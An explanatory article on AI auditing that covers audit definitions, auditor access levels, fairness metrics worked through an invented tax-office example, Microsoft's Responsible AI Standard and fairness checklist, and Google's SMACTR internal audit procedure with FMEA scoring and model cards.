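# AI auditing: how responsible-AI principles become checklists, internal reviews and outside audits

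## What an AI audit is and how it differs from ordinary testing

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated criterion, and it ends in a documented finding. Auditors have examined hiring tools, face recognition products, social media feeds and software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Some auditors work for the company that built the system, some work under contract to it, and some work without its consent. New York City, California and the European Union have passed laws that require audits or related assessments of certain systems.

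Companies, research institutes and governments published many statements of ethical principles for AI in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped these statements and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the statements differed substantially on what the principles mean, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Audits are one response to this problem.

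Suppose a tax office has promised that its AI will be fair and wants a model that picks out tax returns for closer checking. An engineer cannot work out from that promise what to measure. Fairness could mean that the model picks equal shares of younger and older taxpayers, or that it wrongly picks honest taxpayers equally rarely in both groups. The engineer also needs to know how large a difference is acceptable, and who may stop the launch if the difference is larger.

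*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes its case by comparing AI development with medicine, whose four classic principles closely resemble those in AI ethics statements. It argues that principles work in medicine because doctors' shared aims, legal duties and institutions support them. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe legal duties to the patient, whereas private developers owe their principal duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into daily practice (ethics committees, licensing, detailed codes), and boards and courts that can punish negligence. AI development lacked all of these. People can also hold conflicting ideas of what "fair" means in good faith, and each meaning leads to different requirements. Agreement on the word therefore does not justify any particular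 requirement, and each step from principle to norm to design rule needs its own defence.

Mittelstadt cited evidence from outside AI ethics. One study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of professional codes found an effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it. Newer laws have narrowed the gap in legal accountability, but a law that only requires fairness still leaves engineers to work out what fairness means in practice. Mittelstadt's proposed remedies included clear requirements for documentation and for independent ethical auditing.

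### The parts of an audit

In an audit, an auditor uses evidence to judge an object against a criterion and reports a finding to a reader. In the tax office, the object might be the model alone, the model together with the clerks who act on its output, or the whole office. The criterion is a rule, standard or claim. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write that criteria come from technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. Evidence can be test results, records or interviews. The finding states how far the object meets the criterion, and the reader is whoever can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator, a court or the public.

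Disputes over an audit often start with what exactly was audited. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of the US Congress and got 28 false matches to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its advice to accept only matches with 99% confidence. The testers replied that they had used 80%, the product's default setting. They were judging the product as customers received it, while Amazon was judging it as the company recommended using it.

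Developers' ordinary testing can produce the same evidence as an audit. But the development team picks the tests, may move the pass mark and owes nobody a report. Three other activities also get mixed up with audits:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 91% becomes audit evidence once somebody has settled what score is good enough, and for what use.
- In a red-team exercise, testers attack a system to draw out harmful output. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, notes that some exercises look for unforeseen harms and need a broad mix of testers with free rein. Others check whether a given safeguard holds and benefit from specialists with a set protocol. Only a check of that second sort comes close to an audit, because open exploration has no criterion yet.
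- An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before launch, of whom a system may affect and how. It is a forecast, and organisations mostly write it for their own use, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out.

Usage is looser than these definitions. Vecchione and colleagues observed that people now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* is much stricter, requiring an effective external audit to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that its readers can act. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve "audit" for an examination of a system's results, mostly after launch, and use "assurance" when the examiners also study how people built the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI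 Auditing*, call both kinds of examination audits and use "assurance" for the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves, which they grade in levels. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for any assessment, evaluation, audit or verification by outsiders.

### Who does the auditing

In an internal, or first-party, audit, the organisation's own staff do the work. They can usually see the most and are well placed to get faults fixed, but the public rarely learns what they found. One exception came in 2018, when news broke that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a commissioned, or second-party, audit, an outside firm or team works under contract to the audited organisation. An independent, or third-party, auditor has no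 such contract. In 2016, for example, the investigative newsroom ProPublica independently analysed a score for predicting reoffending, sold by the company Northpointe, and showed that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

These cases and definitions come from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field. Of its 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve identified as internal auditors, 16 as commissioned and 11 as independent, so the profession was still small.

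People use the label "third-party" in different ways. The hiring-software company pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" by two academics, and members of the research community protested in an open letter because the company had paid for the study and several employees were co-authors. But *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an older convention in which a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent one engaged specifically for the job, usually with standards fixed in advance. By that convention, unsolicited work by journalists and academics is not an audit. Kim and colleagues use the term for anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system.

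Bogen's questions about independence are more informative. Bogen asks whether the developer controls which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. HireVue, another hiring-software company, hired an outside auditor and then required readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the final report. Critics also accused the company of misrepresenting the results.

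### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's internal parameters and computations. Documentary access covers records such as training data descriptions, test logs and incident reports, and lets the auditor question staff. There are also intermediate levels of access, such as seeing the probability a model assigns to each possible answer.

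In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe what each kind of access allows. A black-box auditor can run test sets and try attacks by hand, but cannot study an output filter separately from the model behind it. There are also far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor can miss rare failures. White-box access lets an auditor compute which changes to an input will most efficiently make the model fail, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it has harmful abilities it does not normally show. Access to records, which they call "outside-the-box" access, lets an auditor trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developers.

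*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the very system under audit and the results reflect how that system behaves in practice. A necessary minimum can still be insufficient, so the two papers conflict less than their emphasis suggests. The claim that the results reflect behavior in practice is more doubtful. In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, engineers had programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a developer could do the same with an opaque model.

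Newer experiments indicate that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could see. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. But access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. Both experiments used small classifiers trained by the researchers, and neither tested the value of records or interviews. Still, they suggest that an outsider with enough data can assess fairness reasonably well from a model's outputs alone, provided the company answers honestly.

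### Two ancestries

AI took the word "audit" from two sources, one of which is the inspection of accounts and of safety. Financial auditors check a company's statements against its records, and US statutes such as the Securities Act of 1933 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 govern this work. Cars, aircraft and food supply chains also undergo independent scrutiny, and Brundage and colleagues note that in many cases it began only after major disasters. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that such audits earn trust only where there are professional auditors, independence and confidence in the institution of auditing, all of which societies had to build over time.

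The other origin of the AI audit is the field test for discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that was still legal. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which people posed as tenants and buyers. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies points to the name as the cause.

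In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues applied this method to internet platforms. They began with SABRE, the reservation system through which American Airlines showed travel agents its own flights first. In 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because nobody can predict how complicated code will behave without the data it runs on. They described five audit designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what the platform showed them. In a scraping audit, they send automated queries. In a sock-puppet audit, they use programs that pose as users, and in a crowdsourced audit, they recruit real people as testers. Sandvig and colleagues favoured crowdsourcing, partly because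 automated access risked breaching US computer-crime law.

All but the code audit are outside-in audits, which study a deployed system through what any user, customer or researcher can observe. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's partly published code, notes that the vast majority of audits of recommendation algorithms still infer behaviour from outputs, and so reveal effects better than mechanisms.

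The two traditions differ in whether they need the cooperation of those being audited. An accountant needs the company's help, while a housing test fails if the landlord recognises it. Sandvig and colleagues also predicted that algorithm audits would meet more resistance than housing tests had, because an algorithm audit usually targets one large company. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually.

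### Two measures of fairness for the same 200 people

In an invented example, the tax office receives 100 returns from younger taxpayers, 50 of which contain a serious error, and 100 from older taxpayers, 20 of which do. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, here for checking. The false positive rate is the share the model flags among people it should not flag, here taxpayers whose returns are correct. The office tries two settings.

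| | Younger (50 faulty, 50 correct) | Older (20 faulty, 80 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1: returns flagged | 30 (25 faulty, 5 correct) | 30 (14 faulty, 16 correct) |
| Selection rate | 30/100 = 30% | 30/100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Setting 2: returns flagged | 30 (25 faulty, 5 correct) | 20 (12 faulty, 8 correct) |
| Selection rate | 30/100 = 30% | 20/100 = 20% |
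| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |

Under setting 1, the office selects both groups at the same rate, but an older taxpayer with a correct return is twice as likely as a younger one to face a needless check. Setting 2 removes that difference but makes the selection rates unequal. Better engineering cannot give both groups a 30% selection rate and a 10% false positive rate. Among older taxpayers, the office would have to flag 30 returns, 8 correct and 22 faulty, but there are only 20 faulty returns in that group.

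The general relation is short. Let *b* be the share of faulty returns in a group, *c* the share of those that the model catches, and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

selection rate = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* = *f* + *b*(*c* − *f*)

If two groups have the same *c* and the same *f*, their selection rates differ by the difference in *b* multiplied by (*c* − *f*). The selection rates are therefore equal only if the groups have equal shares of faulty returns, or if the model is useless because it flags faulty returns no more often than correct ones. Even a model that made no errors would select 50% of the younger group and 20% of the older. The office could equalise both rates in the table by flagging only 20 younger taxpayers, 15 with faulty returns and 5 with correct ones. It would then catch 30% of the faulty returns among the young and 60% among the old, so the groups would differ on a third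 measure.

Someone who thinks the burden of inspection should fall evenly on both groups will want equal selection rates. So may someone who distrusts the figures of 50 and 20, since inspectors who looked harder at the young in the past would have found more errors there. Someone concerned for honest taxpayers will want equal false positive rates. These are harder to audit, because the auditor must find out which returns were correct, including those nobody checked, while a selection rate requires only each person's group and the model's decision. New York City's law on hiring tools compares selection rates, using a figure called the impact ratio. In the tax office, somebody with authority has to choose the measure and the largest tolerable gap before the audit starts, because the 200 returns are compatible with either choice.

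## Microsoft: from six principles to a checklist and a required review

Microsoft formally adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Its engineers then had to turn these words into something they could measure. Microsoft researchers led work on a fairness checklist that teams at any company could adapt. The company also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements its own teams must meet. It introduced the Standard internally in autumn 2019 and published a second version in June 2022.

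### A checklist written with its users

Several organisations had already published AI ethics checklists, mostly without involving their intended users. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, saw a warning in the history of checklists in aviation and surgery. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots had skipped checklist items, or bundled them together, when the items seemed redundant. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote these checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

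Madaio and colleagues therefore recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who were working on 37 products, services or consulting engagements. More than half were product managers, data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers began with 14 interviews about how people handled fairness problems and what they wanted from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drew on existing checklists and earlier research to draft a first version of the checklist, which had six to fourteen items for each of six stages of development.

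In eight workshops, 19 participants used sticky notes to suggest changes, additions and removals, and coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. The researchers revised the draft and drew storyboards of a checklist succeeding or failing inside a company. They took both to 19 more workshops, with 21 participants, and then revised the checklist again. The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* has the following stages.

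| Stage | When a team might use it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Product approval meetings | Ask whether the system should exist and whether it needs AI; list who might be harmed, and consult them |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Choose the data, the fairness criteria and the acceptable deviation from them |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Test against the criteria; test with varied users even if the system meets the criteria; document its limits |
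| Build | Reviews before shipping | Repeat the tests on the production system |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Take part in public benchmarks; set up procedures for complaints, rollback and shutdown |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Monitor the fairness criteria and the system's actual uses; revise the system |

Under the checklist, a team that finds a potential harm should revise the system. If it cannot, it should document why, make contingency plans and "consider aborting development". After launch, it should consider rolling back the system or shutting it down. The checklist contains no numerical thresholds and never requires a team to stop.

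### Why practitioners expected checklists to fail

Participants told Madaio and colleagues that fairness work at their companies mostly depended on a few committed individuals. Engineers noticed problems by chance and discussed them with whoever sat nearby. People who raised concerns risked a reputation for slowing everyone down, and some worried about their careers. Many hoped that a checklist would make fairness questions a normal part of the job. One participant drew a comparison with accessibility reviews, saying that teams had once shipped products despite open accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping".

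They also expected busy teams to ignore a checklist that did not fit their existing meetings. The researchers therefore organised theirs by stage of development, whereas many earlier checklists were organised by principle. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites several earlier studies for the same concern, that practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that do not suit their workflows and incentives. Someone also has to tailor a general checklist to each product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied this problem in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, noting that general-purpose toolkits and checklists can be too vague to use.

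Teams' incentives were harder to fix than the checklist's format. Companies judged teams by performance figures that fairness work did not improve, so team leaders struggled to justify spending time on it. Many participants thought a checklist would matter only if senior leaders made fairness a priority. One suggested showing vice presidents a quarterly green, yellow or red rating of each product manager's progress on fairness.

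Most participants also expected difficulty consulting the people a system affects. A researcher working on a predictive policing system, for example, might interview the police officers who will use it but never speak to the communities they police. After launch, teams typically tracked speed, revenue and user numbers but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand.

All of this is evidence about what practitioners expected. The researchers planned pilots, but in this study they did not follow any team through a product's development with the finished checklist. They recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and contacts at technology companies, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness.

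### From a principle to a test

In the blog post announcing the Standard's second version, Microsoft (2022) explained that each principle has goals, which are outcomes teams must try to secure, and each goal has requirements, which are steps teams must take. Most requirements end in a document, a test or an approval. For example, to meet the human oversight goal under accountability, a team must identify who will oversee the system after launch and record this in an impact assessment. The team must also test, on a near-release version, whether those people can do the job in realistic conditions.

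The Standard (Microsoft, 2022) sets out 17 goals, some for every AI system and others only for particular kinds. The goals for privacy, security and accessibility simply refer teams to existing company policies. Three goals concern fairness: the quality of service that different groups receive, the allocation of resources and opportunities such as loans and jobs, and output that stereotypes, demeans or erases groups.

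Suppose a team applies the quality of service goal to a speech-to-text product. The product and figures below are invented, but the nine steps follow Microsoft's requirements in order.

1. The team identifies groups that might receive worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors. It chooses speakers of a regional dialect, older speakers, and older speakers of the dialect.
2. It checks whether its data include enough speech from each group, and collects more where they do not.
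3. It chooses a measure and a test set. The measure is the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the system gets wrong.
4. It sets targets. No group's error rate should exceed 15%, and no two groups should differ by more than 5 percentage points.
5. It runs the test. The error rate is 9% for the best-served group and 19% for older dialect speakers, so the product misses both targets.
6. It reconsiders the design, including the training data and the algorithm, and takes legal advice on trade-offs. After retraining, the two error rates are 9% and 16%.
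7. It looks for "justifiable factors" that account for the remaining gap, such as background noise.
8. It documents the results and decides how often to repeat the test.
9. It publishes information for customers about which groups may fall short of the targets, what gaps remain and what accounts for them.

The product still misses both targets at the end, but under this goal the team can launch it as long as they disclose the shortfall. Microsoft also didn't prescribe an acceptable error rate or gap, so the team that wants to ship the product sets its own targets. The team does have to write them down, which lets a reviewer compare them with the results.

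Some other goals are stricter. A team that misses its targets for human oversight must consult its reviewers and draw up a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for an intended use, the team must do one of three things: stop advertising that use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

Step 7 also needs care, because a factor can explain a gap without making it harmless. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, a post from June 2022, Microsoft reported that some face-matching errors first attributed to unfairness came from dark or blurry images. It acknowledged that poor images can be unfairly concentrated among particular demographic groups. Microsoft responded with a tool that flags bad lighting, blur and awkward head angles, which helps the people affected more than just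 noting that image quality accounts for the errors.

For products that allocate things such as loans or jobs, the team must set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive them. This limit compares selection rates, while the goal on quality of service can lead a team to compare error rates. A loan-scoring product could fall under both goals, and closing both gaps may then be impossible, as the tax office's figures showed. Microsoft conceded that it is "seldom clear" how to make such trade-offs and told teams to consult a lawyer about them.

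### The impact assessment and the power to refuse

A team must complete an impact assessment and get it approved before development starts. Microsoft's template (2022) divides the assessment into five parts. The team begins by describing the system and listing its intended uses. For each use, the team explains how the system would solve the problem, who the stakeholders are, and what benefits and harms each might expect. It also names the demographic groups that need attention under each fairness goal, and chooses from a list the description that best fits the role of humans in the system.

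The next part covers limitations, predictable failures and misuse, and the part after that covers data. At the end, the team lists the harms it has identified, matches them to goals in the Standard where it can, and outlines remedies. If the team marks a fairness or transparency goal as not applicable, it must explain why. The template has also been used outside Microsoft, for a *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* that New Zealand officials released under the country's Official Information Act.

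Three questions in the form determine whether a system is a "sensitive use". The team must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI if its use or misuse could:

- affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work or healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights.

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how such a case proceeds. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee with special responsibility for these questions, gathers the facts with the Office and the product team, assesses the likely effects and looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the champion takes it to a working group of the internal Aether Committee. In response to a sensitive-use review of Custom Neural Voice, a service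 that makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice, Microsoft restricted who could use the service, defined acceptable uses and added technical controls to help ensure that the speaker takes part.

The second version of the Standard gives nobody an explicit, general veto over launches. The reviewers of an impact assessment can withhold approval, which stops a project before development. If a sensitive use requires stricter quality controls and the system misses its release criteria, the Office of Responsible AI decides "how to proceed", which presumably includes refusing. The template's sign-off is weaker. Each reviewer confirms that people with different expertise contributed to the document, and at least the "PM" (product or program manager) verifies that it is complete, so a reviewer could truthfully sign while believing that the remaining harms are too great.

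### Speech recognition and face analysis

In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for members of some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release testing had not properly accounted for how differently people speak. It hired a sociolinguist, an expert on how speech varies between social groups, and set out to collect more varied data. The company's account gives no later error rates, so it is unclear how far the gap narrowed.

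Microsoft presents this episode as a model for the Standard, whose fairness goals record the steps the company took. So outsiders found the fault, and the internal rule came afterward. The case is good evidence that an outside test can change a company's procedures, but it does not show whether those procedures would have caught the fault.

The Standard contributed more directly to Microsoft's decision to withdraw several face-analysis features. Microsoft announced the withdrawal in June 2022, after outside researchers had tested such products. The features inferred emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup from a picture of a face. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply for access to face recognition, though they could still detect the presence and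 position of a face without applying.

Microsoft linked the withdrawal to a goal called "fit for purpose", which requires a team to document how well a model's output represents the intended concept. Emotion recognition did poorly by that standard, and Microsoft cited the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are and the fact that links between expression and feeling do not hold across regions and demographic groups. It was also concerned about privacy, and about customers using inferred attributes to stereotype people or deny them services.

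More accurate software would not have answered all these objections, because a model can match its training labels perfectly and still fail to detect emotion if the labels record only what a face looks like. The withdrawal is the clearest case in which the Standard's questions led Microsoft to remove something already on sale, although the evidence for the link is Microsoft's own account. Microsoft kept the capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, such as its Seeing AI app for people with disabilities.

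### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has since built a larger organisation around these rules. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a council that meets every quarter under the company's president and chief technology officer. Vice presidents are accountable for their groups' compliance, and division leads and champions help teams carry out the rules. In 2024 the company launched an internal tool that brings the Standard's requirements together.

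Microsoft had redesigned the Standard by the time of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). One chapter now covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Core requirements apply to all models, platforms and applications. Further requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, or conversations in which users may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

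The sensitive-use team had handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them (almost a quarter) between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. In the same period Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day. It probably can't examine all of them in depth, so the way it sorts them matters a lot. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements. The totals count all reviews regardless of outcome, so they don't show how often a review delays or changes a product.

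In one of the report's case studies, the team testing MAI-Image-1, a model that generates pictures from text, found that it could depict children when a user had not explicitly asked for them, for instance when asked for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. In another case, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through a sensitive-use review because it acts on a user's behalf. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission.

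The product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that users of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, would leave out important details. Someone who asks about a sore calf, for example, might not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions and released it in May 2026, first to a limited group of adults in the United States.

Microsoft selected these examples and does not compare them with similar products that skipped review. Its engineers might have added an approval step to Copilot Cowork without a review. The change to the image filter is stronger evidence, because a test exposed a specific fault and the team corrected it despite some drawback to the product.

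### The box-ticking objection

Several participants in the checklist study feared that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance, and that teams might complete each item superficially and skip the difficult discussion. One participant recalled people who had wrongly assumed that completing a security checklist made their software secure. Others expected teams to game any numerical threshold, especially where product managers gain from appearing to have done the right thing.

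Madaio and colleagues designed their checklist around this objection. They left out thresholds and worded the items as prompts for discussion, with verbs such as "scrutinize". They modeled it on the checklists used in structural engineering, which ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including those nobody could have listed in advance. They also pointed to surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after checklists were introduced, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

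Participants also saw a drawback to having no formal process. One said that when a team runs short of time, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". This is a good argument for requiring some procedure, even if some teams will follow it half-heartedly.

But a list of discussion prompts gives an auditor little to check. The auditor can confirm that a meeting took place, but will find it hard to judge whether anyone there thought seriously about the harms. Microsoft's Standard gives the auditor more to check because it produces a written target and a test result, but it is also easier to game. If the hypothetical speech team had set its limits at 20% and 10 points, its first version would have passed even though older dialect speakers got more than twice as many errors as the best-served group. Someone outside the product team needs the authority to challenge such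 a target. Google's SMACTR procedure gives that role to separate internal auditors.

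## Google: a five-stage internal audit before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for auditing an AI product while a company is still building it. The paper was published in January 2020 by a group from Google and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts Google among its partners. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document the work produces. A dedicated team of the company's own employees carries out the audit. Because the industry had no agreed standard, the team judges the product against the company's declared AI principles.

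An AI product can pass its engineering tests and still break the company's ethical commitments, just as a power plant can run reliably and still pollute. Raji and colleagues therefore wanted a separate, deliberately slow and methodical examination of social harm that could lead the company to abandon the product.

| Stage | Question | Who answers | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What is the product for, whom might it harm, and which principles apply? | The product team states its plans; auditors and an ethics board review them | Product requirements, statement of principles, ethical review, social impact assessment |
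| Mapping | Who is building what, and what could go wrong? | Auditors, who interview staff and read past records | Map of the people involved, system overview, interview findings, first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Has the team documented its data and model? | The product team supplies the documents; auditors check them | Datasheets, model cards, audit checklist |
| Testing | Does the system break the principles? | Auditors | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
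| Reflection | Which risks remain, and what should change? | Auditors and engineers, who report to the company's leaders | Final risk analysis, remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

### Two invented products

Raji and colleagues illustrated the stages with a fictional consulting firm, Company X, which has five AI principles and two clients. One client makes photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for possible child abuse.

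In the scoping stage, the auditors find that the photo booth could do little harm beyond annoying or excluding customers, while an error by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family. The ethics board that reviews such plans should include outside experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers for a preliminary judgement, then whether they might come to regret it.

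Mapping relies on interviews because decisions that each made sense to the engineer who made them can still add up to a dangerous system. The auditors realise that the photo booth may not work for autistic customers or for people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face. Too many false alarms from the screening tool will overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while missed cases will leave children in danger. The auditors also ask which of these errors the engineers have chosen to reduce.

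The auditors then collect documents. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger. According to the model's documentation, a smile should not be treated as proof of happiness. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

In the testing stage, the auditors feed the smile detector images chosen to confuse it, and find that it works less well for some underrepresented groups. They run the screening tool on varied family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. Both products also raise privacy concerns, because one processes faces and the other children's records.

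Reflection leads to different outcomes for the two products. Company X could approve the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces, leaving the automatic trigger off until the customer agrees to it, and explaining how it stores the pictures. The screening tool is much harder to fix, and the company may suspend or cancel it.

These findings and the clients are fictional, so they show how the stages fit together but not how often a real audit would find such faults. The paper does not cover how a company chooses which products to audit, and it sets no limit on how much worse the smile detector may perform for one group than another. The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders, who make the final decision on whether to launch.

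### What the procedure borrows

The analysis of possible failures comes from aerospace and other safety engineering. Raji and colleagues also took checklists from aerospace, and they preferred open questions because these discourage box-ticking. They also borrowed traceability, the ability to follow each part of a design back to the requirement it serves. This is difficult in AI because nobody can say which requirement a particular number inside a trained model serves.

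They took the design history file from the medical device industry. US law requires device makers to keep this full record of how they developed and checked a product. Makers must also state a device's intended use, which determines how strictly they must control its design. A tongue depressor needs far less control than a brain implant. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that recognises cats would need a more thorough audit if a hospital used it to recognise tumours.

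Financial auditing contributed the idea that internal auditors should have access to any records and staff they need. Raji and colleagues also cited international surveys of tax compliance, in which a fixed and vetted audit method was one of the best ways to persuade companies to accept an audit's results. This is one reason to publish a standard procedure instead of relying on each auditor's judgement.

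Commercial aviation has about one accident per two million flights, but this record is weak evidence that internal audits work. Manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators contributed to it, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal audits were only one part of a larger system of checks. Aerospace and medical device companies also tend to fix their requirements and document each step, while AI teams often change a product every few weeks. Changing one part of a model's data can alter its behaviour elsewhere.

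### Scoring a possible failure

The aerospace method is called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists each way a product could fail, works out the consequences, and decides which failures to deal with first. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet applied it to the ethical risks of AI products in use. Their version combines likelihood and severity into a rating of high, medium or low. Many engineers use numbers instead, rating severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three. The ratings below are invented to illustrate this.

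| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool wrongly flags a family | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Photo booth misses a customer's smile | 3 | 10 | 8 | 240 |

Both failures score 240, so they get the same priority, though one may separate a child from its parents and the other spoils a photograph. The ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings doesn't give a clear measure of risk.

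Small disagreements between auditors also change the score a lot. An auditor who rated the screening tool one point lower on each scale would score it 7 × 4 × 5 = 140, while one who rated it a point higher on each would score it 9 × 6 × 7 = 378. And if supervisors started rechecking flagged cases, the difficulty of detection might fall from 6 to 3, which would halve the score from 240 to 120 even though the tool still flagged as many innocent families as before.

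The score doesn't show whether those families are mostly poor or mostly from one ethnic group, so the auditors have to test that separately. It also doesn't establish what level of risk is acceptable, and it leaves out failures that nobody thought of. Raji and colleagues tried to catch more of those failures by adding open-ended "what if" questions and a study of the product's social effects. FMEA is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding whether to launch.

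### Datasheets and model cards as evidence

The auditors get much of their evidence from two kinds of document. A datasheet for a dataset describes how people collected the data, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it, and what the data are suitable for. The name comes from the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with their components. A model card is a short published document that gives a model's intended uses, limits and test results, including how well it works for different groups of people.

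An auditor can compare these documents with the planned product. If the datasheet shows that the dataset has few older faces, and the photo booth will be installed in a retirement home, the auditor knows to test the product on older faces. But the product team normally writes both documents, so the auditor still has to check the claims in them.

Many current model cards leave out information an auditor would want. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90 covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. Only about 60 listed unsuitable uses, and about 20 discussed how well people could interpret the model's workings. *MetaGAI* (2026), which tests software that writes model cards, cites a large earlier study that found the sections on evaluation and limitations were often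 missing or incomplete.

Even a complete model card may not let an auditor repeat a test. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing for generative models, notes that model cards disclose little about how developers scored their models' answers. It proposes a "fairness card" that would identify the people or models that did the scoring, along with their instructions and pass marks. Without these details, an auditor who got a different result could not tell whether the model or the scoring had changed.

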